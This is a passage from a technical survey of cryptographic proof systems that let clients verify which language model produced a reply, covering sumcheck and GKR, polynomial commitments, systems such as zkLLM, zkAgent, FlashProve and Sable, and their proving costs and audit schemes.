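In the example, the verifier computed Ã(2, 4) and B̃(4, 3) itself. If A is the output of an earlier layer, the verifier doesn't have it, so the prover can state the two values, 9 and 16, instead. The verifier checks that their product is 43, and then has two claims left to settle. The claim about B concerns the weights. The claim about A has the same form as the original claim about C, so the parties can run sumcheck again on the operation that produced A.

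This is the idea of the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, who published it in 2008. They described it for circuits of additions and multiplications arranged in layers. If Vᵢ is the table of values in layer i, counting from the output, then

Ṽᵢ(z) = Σ eq(z, p)·[add(p, a, b)·(Ṽᵢ₊₁(a) + Ṽᵢ₊₁(b)) + mult(p, a, b)·Ṽᵢ₊₁(a)·Ṽᵢ₊₁(b)].

Here p runs over the gates of layer i, and a and b run over the gates of the layer before it in the computation. The polynomials add and mult are the extensions of tables that record the wiring, with a 1 wherever gate p adds or multiplies, respectively, the values of a and b. Sumcheck turns a claim about the left side into claims about Ṽᵢ₊₁ at two random points.

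The prover and verifier merge the two claims into one, because otherwise the number of claims could double at every layer. Suppose the claims are Ã(2, 4) = 9 and Ã(7, 1) = 16. The line (2 + 5t, 4 − 3t) passes through both points, at t = 0 and t = 1. The prover sends the values of Ã along this line as a polynomial, 9 + 7t. The verifier checks that it equals 9 at t = 0 and 16 at t = 1, then draws a random t, say 10. The single remaining claim is that Ã(52, 75) = 79. Proofs of neural networks often need a step like this, for example because attention uses the same activations to compute queries, keys and values.

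At the end of the chain, the only claims left are about the prompt, which the verifier can check alone, and the weights. Communication grows with the number of layers times the logarithm of the circuit's size. Because claims move from the output to the input, the prover must go through the model in both directions. Solberg's Sable makes one pass to compute and commit to the intermediate values and another to prove them. It recomputes each layer's values when it needs them, so it never holds more than one layer's witness.

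GKR was too slow to use at first, because a naive prover takes time proportional to S³ for a circuit with S gates. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler reduced this to S log S, and Thaler later removed the logarithm for circuits with regular wiring. In tests, that made the prover 200 to 250 times faster, and less than ten times slower than a program that only evaluates the circuit. Regular wiring also helps the verifier, which has to evaluate add and mult at a random point without reading the whole circuit. Neural networks suit the protocol well because they repeat a few operations over large tables. Provers for neural networks usually treat a whole matrix product as one step, using the shorter formula above, instead of listing its gates.

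### Polynomial commitments

For each weight matrix, the chain ends in a claim such as B̃(4, 3) = 16. A client without the weights can check this claim using a polynomial commitment. The provider commits to B̃ before the request arrives and later sends an opening proof that the committed polynomial equals 16 at (4, 3). To pass this check after answering with different weights, the provider would need their polynomial to match B̃ at a random point chosen after the commitment. For closed models, zero-knowledge versions of sumcheck also mask the values the parties exchange, with little overhead.

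One family of commitments uses elliptic curves, sets of points that can be added to one another. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) uses one such scheme, Hyrax, which arranges the weights in a square and commits to each row separately. The commitment to a row (w₁, w₂) is the point w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + sH, where G₁, G₂ and H are public points and s is a secret random number. Adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their rows, so the verifier can compute a commitment to a weighted sum of rows without seeing the rows. To open B̃ at (4, 3), the verifier adds −3 times the first row's commitment to 4 times the second's, which gives a commitment to (13, 14). The prover then proves that −2·13 + 3·14 = 16 without revealing 13 or 14. A model with 2^30 weights needs 32,768 row commitments, but the length of the opening proof grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights.

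These schemes require the proof's field to have as many elements as the group of points, which is why zkLLM's prime is so large. Hyrax needs no trusted setup. KZG, another elliptic-curve scheme, has even shorter openings, but its setup requires somebody to generate public points from a secret number and then destroy the number, because anyone who knows it can forge openings.

The other family uses error-correcting codes and hashes. A Reed-Solomon code treats a list of numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and records the polynomial's values at more points than are needed to determine it. The first row of B, (5, 6), becomes 5 + 6X. At the points 1, 10, −1 and −10, its values modulo 101 are 11, 65, 100 and 46. The prover puts these four values in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than one point, so the encoding of any other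 row differs in at least three of the four values.

To evaluate the row's extension at 4, the prover folds the list:

1. The values at 1 and −1 determine the coefficients: (11 + 100)/2 = 5 and (11 − 100)/2 = 6, modulo 101.
2. Mixing the coefficients with weights −3 and 4 gives −15 + 24 = 9.
3. The values at 10 and −10 also give 9. This agreement shows that the four values belong together. If the prover had put 66 in place of 65, the second pair would give 38.

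With a longer list, each fold halves the length and uses a fresh challenge, until all the remaining values are equal. That common value is the multilinear extension's value at the point whose coordinates are the challenges. A verifier cannot check every pair, so it picks random positions in the original list and follows each one through all the folds. This test, called FRI, shows only that the list is close to a proper encoding, which is enough because different encodings are far apart. BaseFold is a commitment scheme that runs this folding alongside a sumcheck with the same challenges. The sumcheck converts a claim about any chosen point, such as (4, 3), into a claim about the challenge point.

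Opening random positions makes these proofs long. In Sable, each proof opens every column of weights at 153 positions, and each opening needs Merkle hashes.

| | Elliptic-curve schemes (Hyrax, KZG) | Code-and-hash schemes (FRI, BaseFold) |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Prime fixed by the curve, about 255 bits | Can be small, such as 31 or 64 bits |
| Setup | None for Hyrax; a secret to destroy for KZG | None |
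| Size of a complete proof | Under 200 kB for zkLLM | About 19 MB for FlashProve; 106 to 477 MiB for Sable |
| Effect of a large quantum computer | It could forge openings | No known efficient attack |

The choice of commitment explains only part of the gap, because the proof sizes are for different models, prompt lengths and statements. FlashProve and Sable use the same kind of commitment scheme, but their proof sizes differ by a factor of at least six.

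A prover with a quantum computer could find the hidden relations between the public points of an elliptic-curve commitment and use them to open one commitment to different weights. A Hyrax commitment would still hide the weights, because the random term sH makes every row equally likely. The danger is therefore to proofs that a verifier receives after such a computer exists. Xia and colleagues describe the hash-based schemes as plausibly secure against quantum computers. They also note that the interactive proof and the commitment can be chosen largely independently, so a developer can replace a system's commitment and keep its sumcheck part.

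### SafetyNets, zkCNN and attention in zkLLM

*SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) was the first paper to apply this method to neural networks. The client knows the weights and wants to save computing time, so the protocol needs no commitment and hides nothing. It works backward through the network, using Thaler's sumcheck for each matrix product and a new sumcheck for each activation function.

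The only activation function it supports inside the network is squaring, and even that needs a sumcheck of its own. The extension of the list (1, 2) at the point 3 is 4, whose square is 16, but the extension of the squares (1, 4) at the same point is 10. The correct formula for a list Z and its squares Y is

Ỹ(s) = Σ eq(s, x)·Z̃(x)²,

which has degree three in each bit of x. The client computes the final softmax itself.

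On a speech-recognition network with three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons, the client's check was 8 to 82 times faster than running the network, depending on how many inputs it checked together. The proof added about 5% to the time the server needed to run the same network in finite-field arithmetic. This doesn't include any extra time from switching from floating point to finite-field arithmetic. The client and server exchanged less than 8 kB for a batch of 2,048 inputs. The soundness error was below 2^-30.

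SafetyNets does not extend to deep networks, because it never rounds values between layers. Every squaring layer squares the scale of the numbers. In a digit-recognition network with only two such layers, the values reached 1.3 × 10^15 when Ghodsi and colleagues multiplied the inputs and weights by 16 before rounding them to integers. With a factor of 64, they reached 5.6 × 10^21, too large for the prime 2^61 − 1. A network with dozens of layers would need an impractically large prime. It also could not use ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

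*zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) removed several of these limits for convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters over them. It hides the weights and supports ReLU and max pooling, a step that keeps the largest value in each small region. It also introduces a new sumcheck for convolutions. One way to compute a convolution is to apply a Fourier transform to the image and the filter, multiply the results entry by entry, and transform back. A Fourier transform multiplies its input by a fixed matrix whose entries are powers of a single number, so the prover can combine the matrix's rows without writing the matrix out. Proving a transform of length n takes a number of steps proportional to n, while computing it with the usual fast algorithm takes about n log n.

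Liu and colleagues proved one prediction of VGG16, an image classifier with 15 million parameters in their version, in 88.3 seconds. The proof was 341 kB and took 59.3 milliseconds to check. *VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Qu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) later reduced the proving time for this kind of network to 12.6 seconds, about ten times as long as an ordinary prediction takes on a CPU.

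Language models added attention, where softmax appears in every layer and each output depends on a whole row of scores. A table of all possible rows would be impossibly large. Sun and colleagues handle it in five steps:

1. A matrix sumcheck proves the product of the queries and keys, which gives the scores.
2. The prover subtracts one number from all the scores in a row. This does not change the softmax. It picks the number so that the exponentials of the shifted scores add up to one, which makes a division unnecessary.
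3. The prover splits each shifted score into digits and uses the fact that the exponential of a sum is a product. In base 256, for example, exp(−(a + 256b)) = exp(−a)·exp(−256b). Three digits cover 16.8 million possible scores with three tables of 256 rows each, and a lookup argument shows that the prover read every table correctly.
4. The proof does not check the subtracted number directly, since computing it takes a logarithm. It checks that the outputs in each row add up to one, within a tolerance for rounding.
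5. Another matrix sumcheck multiplies the outputs by the values, the third set of numbers that attention uses.

With this method, they proved a pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. The tolerance in step 4 lets the prover shift a row of scores slightly and still pass, so the proof does not determine the attention weights exactly. Sable's constraints, in contrast, allow exactly one output at each step. Newer systems are also based on sumcheck and lookups. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues describe one in *DeepProve* (2026) that proves complete replies from GPT-2 and the small model Gemma 3.

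## Proof systems for language-model inference

To write a reply, a server runs the forward pass many times, each time picking a token and deciding whether to stop. A provider could prove that every forward pass was correct and still steer the reply through those choices. Proof systems for language models differ mainly in how many of these steps they prove.

### What generation adds to a forward pass

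Each pass adds one token to the text. Servers compute each token's keys and values once and keep them in memory, but attention still compares each new token with itself and every earlier token. A text of n tokens needs n(n + 1)/2 comparisons in each attention head, one of several units that run side by side in a layer. That is about 525,000 comparisons for 1,024 tokens and 134 million for 16,384. At the longer length, attention accounts for about half the work of a Sable proof.

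The statement also has to include the rule for choosing a token. With greedy decoding, the server takes the token with the highest score. Two tokens can tie in an integer model, and Sable then takes the one that comes first in the vocabulary. Services often sample instead, which means that they draw a token at random with a probability that depends on its score. A provider who controls the randomness could pick any token the model considers possible and present it as chance. Sable prevents this as follows:

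1. The client sends a random number, called a nonce, with the request.
2. The server hashes the nonce together with the weight commitment, the prompt and the decoding settings. The result is the seed, which the client can recompute.
3. For each position in the reply, the server hashes the seed and the position to get a fraction u between 0 and 1.
4. The integer model turns the scores into whole-number weights, and u selects a token. Suppose three tokens have the weights 4,096, 1,507 and 554, which add up to 6,157. If u = 0.75, the selected value is 0.75 × 6,157, rounded down to 4,617. The first token covers the values 0 to 4,095 and the second covers 4,096 to 5,602, so the server must return the second.

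Because of the rounding, a token less than about 1/8,192 as likely as the top one gets a weight of zero and can never appear. A server can also refuse requests until a client's nonce gives a favorable seed. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

Under Sable's stopping rule, a stop token may appear only at the end of a reply, and a reply without one must have the maximum permitted length.

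In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each layer and uses 8 per token. The proof has to show that the 8 experts used are the ones the router selected. Otherwise, a provider could run a token through the wrong experts and still use only committed weights. Solberg tested a forgery of this kind, and Sable's verifier rejected it.

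Finally, the verifier must know what text went into the model. A client of Sable converts the text into tokens itself and must receive any system prompt in full, since a proof about a text with a hidden beginning proves a different statement. Many providers keep their system prompts secret and would not accept this. Song's FlashProve-Next commits to the hidden prompts along with the weights, and its statement also covers hidden reasoning, but it checks only a random sample of the computation and the tokens.

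### One forward pass: zkLLM and zkGPT

The largest computation that zkLLM proved was a pass of 2,048 tokens through the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. zkGPT proves a pass through GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Neither proof covers a complete reply. Gailly and colleagues, who have a competing system, describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and zkLLM as focused on components such as softmax. In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) similarly note that earlier systems prove only the transformer's own computation and leave out the rest of the inference pipeline, including turning tokens into lists of numbers, encoding their positions and choosing the next token.

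If the proof leaves out the conversion of tokens into lists of numbers, a client cannot tell whether the lists represent the prompt without the model's embedding table, which assigns a list to each token. If the proof ends with scores, the client has to trust the provider's choice of token.

A longer reply also needs a separate proof for every token. Wang and colleagues report that zkGPT's proofs for a 512-token GPT-2 transcript take 4,361 seconds to verify. That is about 8.5 seconds per token.

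### One proof for a whole reply: DeepProve and zkAgent

Most of the work in token-by-token proofs is repetition. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 500, the first proof covers 1,000 positions, the second covers 1,001, and the last covers 1,499. The 500 proofs together cover 624,750 positions, although the text has only 1,500.

A server avoids the repetition by storing earlier keys and values, but this is hard to imitate in a proof. A circuit that followed the server step by step would either grow with the square of the text's length or have to model memory reads and writes, which Gailly and colleagues say adds substantial overhead. DeepProve and zkAgent instead check the finished reply.

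This works because the causal mask prevents each position from using any later token, so the scores at a position are the same whether or not the rest of the text is present. Once the reply exists, the prover can run the prompt and reply through the model together, and this single pass gives the scores from which the server chose every token in the reply. The proof then shows that the pass is correct and that each token in the reply is the one selected by the scores at the position before it. In the example, the pass covers 1,499 positions because the last token doesn't need to go through the model.

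A single pass gives the provider no extra freedom to choose the reply. The scores for the first token of the reply depend only on the prompt, so with greedy decoding only one token passes the check. The prompt and that token then determine the scores for the second token, and so on to the end of the reply.

The argument requires the integer model to round identically in both modes. If the model took its scale from the largest number anywhere in the text, a later token could change the rounding of earlier ones. zkAgent avoids this by deriving its scales from the weights alone, and Sable by giving each position its own scales. zkAgent's design also ensures that an honest prover can always produce a proof.

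zkAgent's proof for the 512-token transcript takes 0.42 seconds to verify, about 10,000 times less than zkGPT's proofs. DeepProve's verifier takes 1 to 3.7 seconds for GPT-2 and Gemma 3. The project's overview, *deep prove*, describes the coverage as running from the token embeddings to the highest-scoring next token, which means greedy decoding.

zkAgent also covers agents, which are models that call tools such as a search engine or a program and then read the results. A provider could invent a tool's result, and a proof about the model alone would treat the invention as ordinary input. Wang and colleagues therefore attach a further proof to each result. It shows either that the data came from a particular website over an encrypted connection or that a particular program produced it. For one run of a coding assistant, the combined proof took 0.28 seconds to verify.

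### Separate proofs for each layer: NanoZK

Another approach is to split the model into layers and prove each one separately. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) links the layer proofs through commitments to the activations between them. The prover commits to the output of layer 1, and the proof for layer 2 has to start from the same commitment. The verifier checks each layer proof and confirms that neighbouring commitments match. Several machines can prove different layers at the same time, and none needs enough memory for the whole model.

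NanoZK's proofs are small, at about 7 kB per layer or 83 kB for the 12 layers of GPT-2. Earlier systems have proofs of 101 to 126 kB for models of this size. But NanoZK's proving times for GPT-2 are projections, because its tests of complete layers stop at lists of 128 numbers and GPT-2 uses lists of 768. Verification could also become slow, since the attention part of one layer takes 3.4 seconds to verify with lists of 256 numbers.

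NanoZK has a budgeted mode in which an auditor checks only some of the layers, starting with those that have the highest Fisher information. Fisher information measures how strongly small changes in a layer's weights affect the model's output. In GPT-2, the highest-ranked half of the layers accounts for 64.7% of the total Fisher information, compared with 54.3% for a random half.

This figure is not the probability of catching a cheating provider. If one layer goes unchecked, the provider can invent its output, and the proofs for the later layers will still be valid because they show only that those layers processed their inputs correctly. Wang says full soundness requires checking every layer, and that the budgeted mode assumes either that the provider does not know which layers the auditor selected or that a chance of detection is enough. The selection is difficult to keep secret because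 the provider has the weights and can compute the same ranking. If the auditor instead checked a random half of the layers, drawn after the provider had sent all the proofs, it would have a 50% chance of catching a provider who cheated in one layer.

### FlashProve

FlashProve is the first of these systems to work at the scale of a large commercial model. Its developers, from Anthropic and several partners including EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open mixture-of-experts model. They used a third party's 4-bit version of the weights, so the proofs are about an integer model based on that version.

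The provider first spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, and the commitment then serves roughly 16 million requests. The prover works on replies that already exist. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, attributes its speed to three design choices:

- Only the active experts need proving. Maverick has 400.7 billion parameters, but each token uses about 16 billion of them.
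- The weights stream through the GPU one layer-sized segment at a time. At 4 bits each, they take up about 200 GB, and the GPU has 80 GB of memory. The rest stays in the host computer, which needs about 290 GB.
- The prover handles requests in batches. A batch of 24 gives more than six times the throughput of a single request.

Each 18.78 MB proof hides the weights, and the verifier needs no GPU. Verification takes 21 seconds on a single processor thread, only 4 seconds longer than on 24 threads, so a more powerful machine would save a client little time.

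Anthropic's model Claude helped build the system. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the team wrote the main security guarantees as machine-checked proofs because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. These proofs, written in Lean, establish that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. The system also has two verifiers, a fast one in C++ and a slow reference version in Lean. Pogorelec reports that they agreed on every test proof, although the team does not promise that the running code matches the Lean protocol in every respect.

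The statement itself is narrower than the idea of a "proved reply" suggests. The most detailed account of its limits comes from Solberg, whose Sable is a rival system:

- A request can have at most 1,024 tokens. Solberg's test prompts for GSM8K, which contain eight worked examples, average 1,330 tokens and would not fit.
- By default, a proof checks one token, namely the greedy choice that follows the text in the window. A client who wanted this check for each token of a 500-token reply would need 500 proofs, or about 9.4 GB.
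- An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser criterion than greedy choice.
- No policy checks sampling, and a reply that the provider cuts short passes as a shorter reply.

The reported speed of about 110 tokens per second counts all the tokens in the windows. A batch of 24 windows contains 24,576 tokens and takes about 223 seconds, but the default policy checks only 24 output tokens in that batch.

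The looser criterion allows for the fact that the integer model sometimes prefers a different token from the 16-bit model. Because of this, a reply from an honest server running the 16-bit model would probably contain several tokens that fail a strict test. But the looser criterion also gives a dishonest server some choice among plausible tokens.

### Sable

Sable's statement has five parts: the weight commitment, the decoding policy, the prompt, the reply and the client's nonce. The decoding policy fixes the temperature, the maximum length and the stop tokens. Given the other four parts, the integer model can produce at most one reply, and a valid proof shows that the server returned it. The reply must therefore come from that integer model, whereas FlashProve's optional policy can accept text from a different version.

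Like zkAgent, Sable proves a whole reply in one pass. It handles texts of up to 16,384 tokens on a GPU with 96 GB of memory, but ran out of memory in a trial with 32,768 tokens. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the system that the company Attestable announced in August 2026 also has a limit of 16K tokens, which the company calls temporary.

The proofs are large. For Qwen2.5-32B, they grow from 134.8 MiB at 4,096 tokens to 345.7 MiB at 16,384, and verification time on one processor core grows from 19 to 40 seconds. More than half of the 4,096-token proof is opened data. The prover arranges its values in about 32,600 columns, and each of 153 random queries opens four numbers per column, which comes to 76 MiB at four bytes per number. Hashes and the messages of the sumcheck protocols make up most of the rest.

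Sable is also not zero-knowledge, so its proofs can expose prompts as well as weights. One proof can cover several requests, but the verifier needs all the prompts and replies and sees some of the intermediate values. A provider therefore cannot combine different clients' requests in one proof without revealing them to the other clients, unless an auditor who is allowed to see everything checks the proof.

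### Coverage, secrecy and size

The table compares what one proof covers in each system. The sizes and times come from different models and machines, so only large differences are meaningful.

| System | What one proof covers | Hides the weights | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | A forward pass, without the choice of token | Yes | Under 200 kB | – |
| zkGPT | Part of the computation for one token | Yes | About 0.1 MB | About 8.5 s per token |
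| DeepProve | All tokens of a greedy reply | Yes | – | 1 to 3.7 s |
| zkAgent | A whole transcript, including tool results | Yes | – | 0.42 s for 512 tokens |
| NanoZK | A forward pass, as linked layer proofs | Yes | About 83 kB for 12 layers | 22 ms to 3.4 s per part of a layer |
| FlashProve | One greedy token by default; optionally a stored reply under a looser test | Yes | 18.78 MB | 17 s on 24 threads, 21 s on one |
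| Sable | A whole reply, with sampling and stopping | No | 106 to 477 MiB across three models | 19 to 56 s on one core |

DeepProve and zkAgent come closest to combining wide coverage with secrecy and fast verification, but their published results are for small models. For larger models, a client must currently choose between FlashProve, which offers secrecy, and Sable, which proves a fuller statement.

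Recursion could narrow this gap. The prover would run the verifier on the long proof and then make a second, much shorter proof that the verifier accepted. ZK-DeepSeek already merges proofs in this way, and Wang reports that their size stays constant regardless of the size of the computation. For Sable, the second proof could also add the missing zero knowledge, but recursion is difficult because Sable's verifier is a large program. For a 4,096-token proof of Qwen2.5-32B, it computes 4.2 million hash steps, down from 17.8 million in an earlier version, and 11 million multiplications in the larger field. Solberg has built the circuit for the hashes, but not the one for the multiplications or the layers that would hide the weights.

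## What proofs cost and whether frontier-scale models can be proved

Checking a proof takes seconds, but making one can occupy a powerful GPU for minutes, even if the server needed only a second or two to generate the reply. The time and hardware needed to make proofs therefore determine where a provider could use these systems.

### Where the prover's time goes

Xia and colleagues give four reasons why proving a computation is so much slower than running it. The most basic is that AI chips are not designed for the arithmetic that proofs use. These chips get their speed from tensor cores, which multiply matrices of 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Field elements do not fit these units directly, so nearly all GPU provers use the slower general-purpose integer units. In a 255-bit field, one schoolbook multiplication takes 64 products of 32-bit pieces, followed by a reduction modulo p.

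The witness is also much larger than the model. When Qwen2.5-32B processes 16,384 tokens, Sable commits to about 600 billion intermediate values, roughly 18 times the number of weights. At four bytes each, these values would need 2.4 TB, but Solberg's GPU has 96 GB of memory. An ordinary server discards almost all of them as soon as the next step has used them.

A prover has to commit to them instead and later prove the openings. In Sable, the error-correcting code also doubles the amount of data to hash.

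When data does not fit on the GPU, the prover must either move it to the host computer and back or compute it again. These transfers took at most 8% of the proving time in the cases Xia and colleagues could measure. Running out of memory was a bigger problem. DeepProve needed 260 GB of host memory for 1,024 tokens of a model with 0.27 billion parameters, and it failed on a 7-billion-parameter model in every configuration the researchers tried.

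The slowest step varied across the six provers timed. For zkLLM, on one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, opening commitments took the most time at 1,024 tokens (35.9%). At 2,048 tokens, computing the witness took 44.0% and the openings 25.5%. Sumchecks took 80 to 85% of the time for Expander, a prover run on a single transformer block. For ZKTorch, a compiler tested on a smaller block, making the commitments took the most time, at 56.3%.

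The shift with length happens because opening the weights takes the same time however long the text is. In a prover for fine-tuning, opening the weights took about 11.5 seconds at every length from 64 to 2,048 tokens, while the time to open intermediate values grew from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. A provider whose clients send long prompts would gain little from faster weight openings.

### Published proving times

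The A100, H100 and RTX PRO 6000 in the table are Nvidia GPUs. The speeds are the developers' own figures or are calculated from them.

| System | Date | Model and parameters | Hardware | Tokens | Proving time | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | Llama 2, 13B | One A100 | 2,048 | 803 s | 2.6 |
| zkGPT | 2025 | GPT-2, 0.12B | CPU server | About 32 | 21.8 s | 1.5 |
| zkAgent | February 2026 | GPT-2, 0.12B | CPU server | 512 | 0.30 s per token | 3.3 |
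| DeepProve | May 2026 | GPT-2, 0.12B | CPU server | – | 174 tokens per minute | 2.9 |
| DeepProve | May 2026 | Gemma 3, 0.27B | CPU server | – | 86 tokens per minute | 1.4 |
| Attestable (company's figures, proof system undisclosed) | August 2026 | Gemma 4, 31B | One H100 | 16,384 | – | 53 |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7B (16B active) | One H100 | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | 110 |
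| Sable | Late 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 44 |
| Sable | Late 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 41 |

Xia and colleagues inferred zkGPT's number of tokens from the size of its matrices. The zkAgent figure comes from the latest version of the paper. An earlier version by Wang and colleagues gives 0.40 seconds per token.

The startup Attestable calls its figures alpha results. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the company has not named its proof system or published the prover's memory use, so outsiders cannot judge how sound the proofs are. The speed is plausible, since Sable reaches a similar speed on a model of similar size. The claimed proof size of 4.35 to 7.92 MiB would be much smaller than Sable's hundreds of MiB.

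The rows are not directly comparable because they mix CPUs with GPUs of different generations and the systems prove different statements. Sable does not hide the weights, and FlashProve by default checks only one output token per window. To allow for model size, Solberg divides the proving time by the number of tokens and by the number of parameters that each token uses. The result is 30.2 picoseconds for zkLLM, 0.56 for FlashProve and 0.48 to 0.75 for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B. Sable's figure is much higher on the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, at 3.36 to 6.27 picoseconds, partly because attention and the commitment to all 30.5 billion weights require the same work however few experts a token uses.

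Xia and colleagues repeated two of the measurements. DeepProve proved 57.1 tokens per minute on their CPU, while its developers report 64 for the same setting. For zkLLM, they timed one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model using a reworked version of the public code. At that speed, all 32 layers would take about 25.5 minutes. That is almost twice the time reported for the 13-billion-parameter model, though Xia and colleagues used a slower variant of the A100.

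### Overhead against ordinary inference

Prover overhead is the time it takes to produce a proof divided by the time it takes to run the computation being proved, so it depends as much on the baseline as on the prover. Solberg's baseline is Sable's own serving engine, which runs the same integer model. The engine takes 1.86 seconds to process a 4,096-token text, including generating the last 16 tokens. The proof takes 50 times as long, and the ratio falls to 41 at 16,384 tokens. SGLang, a widely used serving program, processes the 4,096-token text in about 1.06 seconds with the model in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Against that baseline, the overhead is about 90.

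The overhead also depends on how the text is divided between prompt and reply. A server needs much longer for each token of a reply than for each token of a prompt, while Sable's proving time depends almost entirely on the total length. If the reply made up 512 of the 4,096 tokens, Solberg's engine would need about 20 seconds when serving one client at a time, and the overhead would drop below 5. That figure would understate the overhead in practice, because real servers generate many replies at once. The engine also generates Qwen3-30B-A3B's replies slowly, which lowers that model's reported overhead to between 17 and 21. A 4,096-token proof takes 41 times as long as reading the prompt alone.

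Pogorelec reports that FlashProve's overhead is about 72 across all test runs and about 94 at the heaviest load. These figures are per-GPU comparisons with the serving program vLLM running the same model in FP8 on eight H100s. The higher figure is probably the better guide for a busy provider, because ordinary serving is most efficient under heavy load. Both systems therefore have an overhead of roughly 90 against FP8 serving, although they prove different things.

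### The price of proving all answers, or a sample

Solberg's GPU rents for $2.50 an hour, so 92.5 seconds cost 6.4 cents. For 4,096 tokens of prompt and reply, that is about $16 per million tokens. Putting four texts of this length into one proof lowers the price to about $11. Ordinary serving with SGLang on the same GPU would cost about 18 cents per million tokens. Few providers would pay that much more for every answer, but a few cents is affordable for an answer that somebody may later dispute.

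For everything else, a provider could prove a random sample. If proofs cost 72 to 94 times as much as serving and the provider proves one answer in 1,000, the extra cost is 72/1,000 to 94/1,000 of the serving cost, or 7 to 9%. The audit could work as follows:

1. The provider answers requests as usual and puts every request and reply into a Merkle tree, together with the random seed.
2. At the end of each hour, it publishes the root.
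3. An auditor then draws random numbers that select one answer in 1,000.
4. The provider proves the selected answers. A missing proof counts as a failure.

The provider must commit to its answers before the auditor draws the sample. If the provider knew the sample in advance, it could use the advertised model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest, and it would pass every audit. If it learned the sample after answering but before publishing the root, it could replace the sampled answers in the record with correct ones. Clients also need to check that the tree contains the answers they received, since the provider could otherwise record answers it never sent.

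A provider that falsifies m answers escapes detection with probability 0.999^m, which is 37% for 1,000 false answers and 1% for about 4,600. The audit would soon expose a provider that secretly moved a tenth of its traffic to a smaller model, but it would miss a single manipulated answer 99.9% of the time.

The 7 to 9% also excludes the cost of serving a model whose answers the provider can prove. Solberg's engine for Sable's integer model takes about 75% longer than SGLang to generate the same text. Until somebody builds a faster engine, the slowdown would cost the provider far more than the audit itself. With FlashProve, the 7 to 9% covers only the default one-token checks.

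### Frontier models

FlashProve has proved computations of a model with 400.7 billion parameters, so model size alone is no longer an obstacle, but computations on long texts are harder to prove.

Sable's measurements allow a rough estimate of the proving time for longer texts. One text of 16,384 tokens takes 397.5 seconds to prove, while four texts of 4,096 tokens take 253.1 seconds in a single proof. The four short texts have the same total number of tokens but need only a quarter of the attention comparisons. If the whole difference is due to attention, attention takes about 193 seconds of the longer proof and everything else takes about 205. Gemma 4 31B accepts up to 256K tokens, 16 times the length of the longer text. At that length, attention would take 256 times as long and the other work 16 times as long, so a proof for Qwen2.5-32B would take about 14.6 hours on one GPU and cost about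 $37.

Ordinary inference also does this extra attention work, so the overhead would not necessarily rise. Models in which most layers attend only to nearby tokens would also need much less time. But the proof would not fit in memory. Sable already fails at 32,768 tokens, so proving a longer text would require splitting each layer's witness into parts or across several GPUs.

Latency is a separate problem from cost, because adding machines can shorten the wait for a proof without making it cheaper. Gailly and colleagues increased DeepProve's speed to 1,855 tokens per minute by distributing the work. Auditors can wait hours for proofs, but an agent that needed one before each action could not. zkAgent took 99.74 seconds to prove a single run of a coding assistant.

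All the results in the table are for text. Encoders for images and sound consist largely of matrix products, convolutions and the same non-linear functions, so they do not seem to require a new kind of proof. But the statement being proved would have to specify in exact arithmetic how the server resizes an image and divides it into pieces. Otherwise, a provider could alter the input before the proved computation begins.

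### Dedicated hardware and the trend

Specialized chips could speed up proof generation, but few are designed for language models. Of the 20 accelerators that Xia and colleagues reviewed, nine focus on the main operations of older proof systems, such as adding up millions of elliptic-curve points. None is built around lookup arguments. Only three designs come with tests on neural networks, and those networks are all convolutional.

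Speeding up one operation speeds up the whole proof by a smaller factor. One GPU design made sumcheck about 8 times faster but complete proofs only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster. A design for reprogrammable chips made a commitment scheme up to 264 times faster and a complete proof 3.85 times faster. If zkLLM spends 44% of its time computing the witness, even infinitely fast hardware for everything else would make it less than 2.3 times faster.

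Tensor cores may be a better prospect than custom chips, because AI providers already own them. A custom chip might also be obsolete before it ships, since the leading proof systems have moved from 256-bit fields to much smaller ones within a few years. *TensorZKP*, a 2026 paper that Xia and colleagues review, builds field arithmetic out of low-precision matrix products. It reports a speed 36.2 times that of a prover on the GPU's ordinary units, but no results for neural networks.

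Progress has been fast so far. In January 2023, Cao and colleagues were still testing provers on simple fully connected networks. Between zkLLM in 2024 and Sable in 2026, proving time per parameter and token fell by a factor of 40 to 64. Another improvement of that size would cut the overhead from about 90 to about 2.

That extrapolation is weak because it rests on only two systems, and Sable's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's. Sable also lacks zero knowledge, although FlashProve achieved a similar reduction while keeping it. The move to small fields, another likely source of the gain, is hard to repeat. Solberg's model, which counts the necessary operations and assumes they run at the hardware's rated speed, gives 37.7 seconds for the 4,096-token proof instead of 92.5. Even a prover that reached this speed would take more than 35 times as long as SGLang, so most of the remaining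 reduction would have to come from protocols that need less computation or from hardware that these provers do not yet use.

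## Commitments to weights and audits of accuracy and fairness

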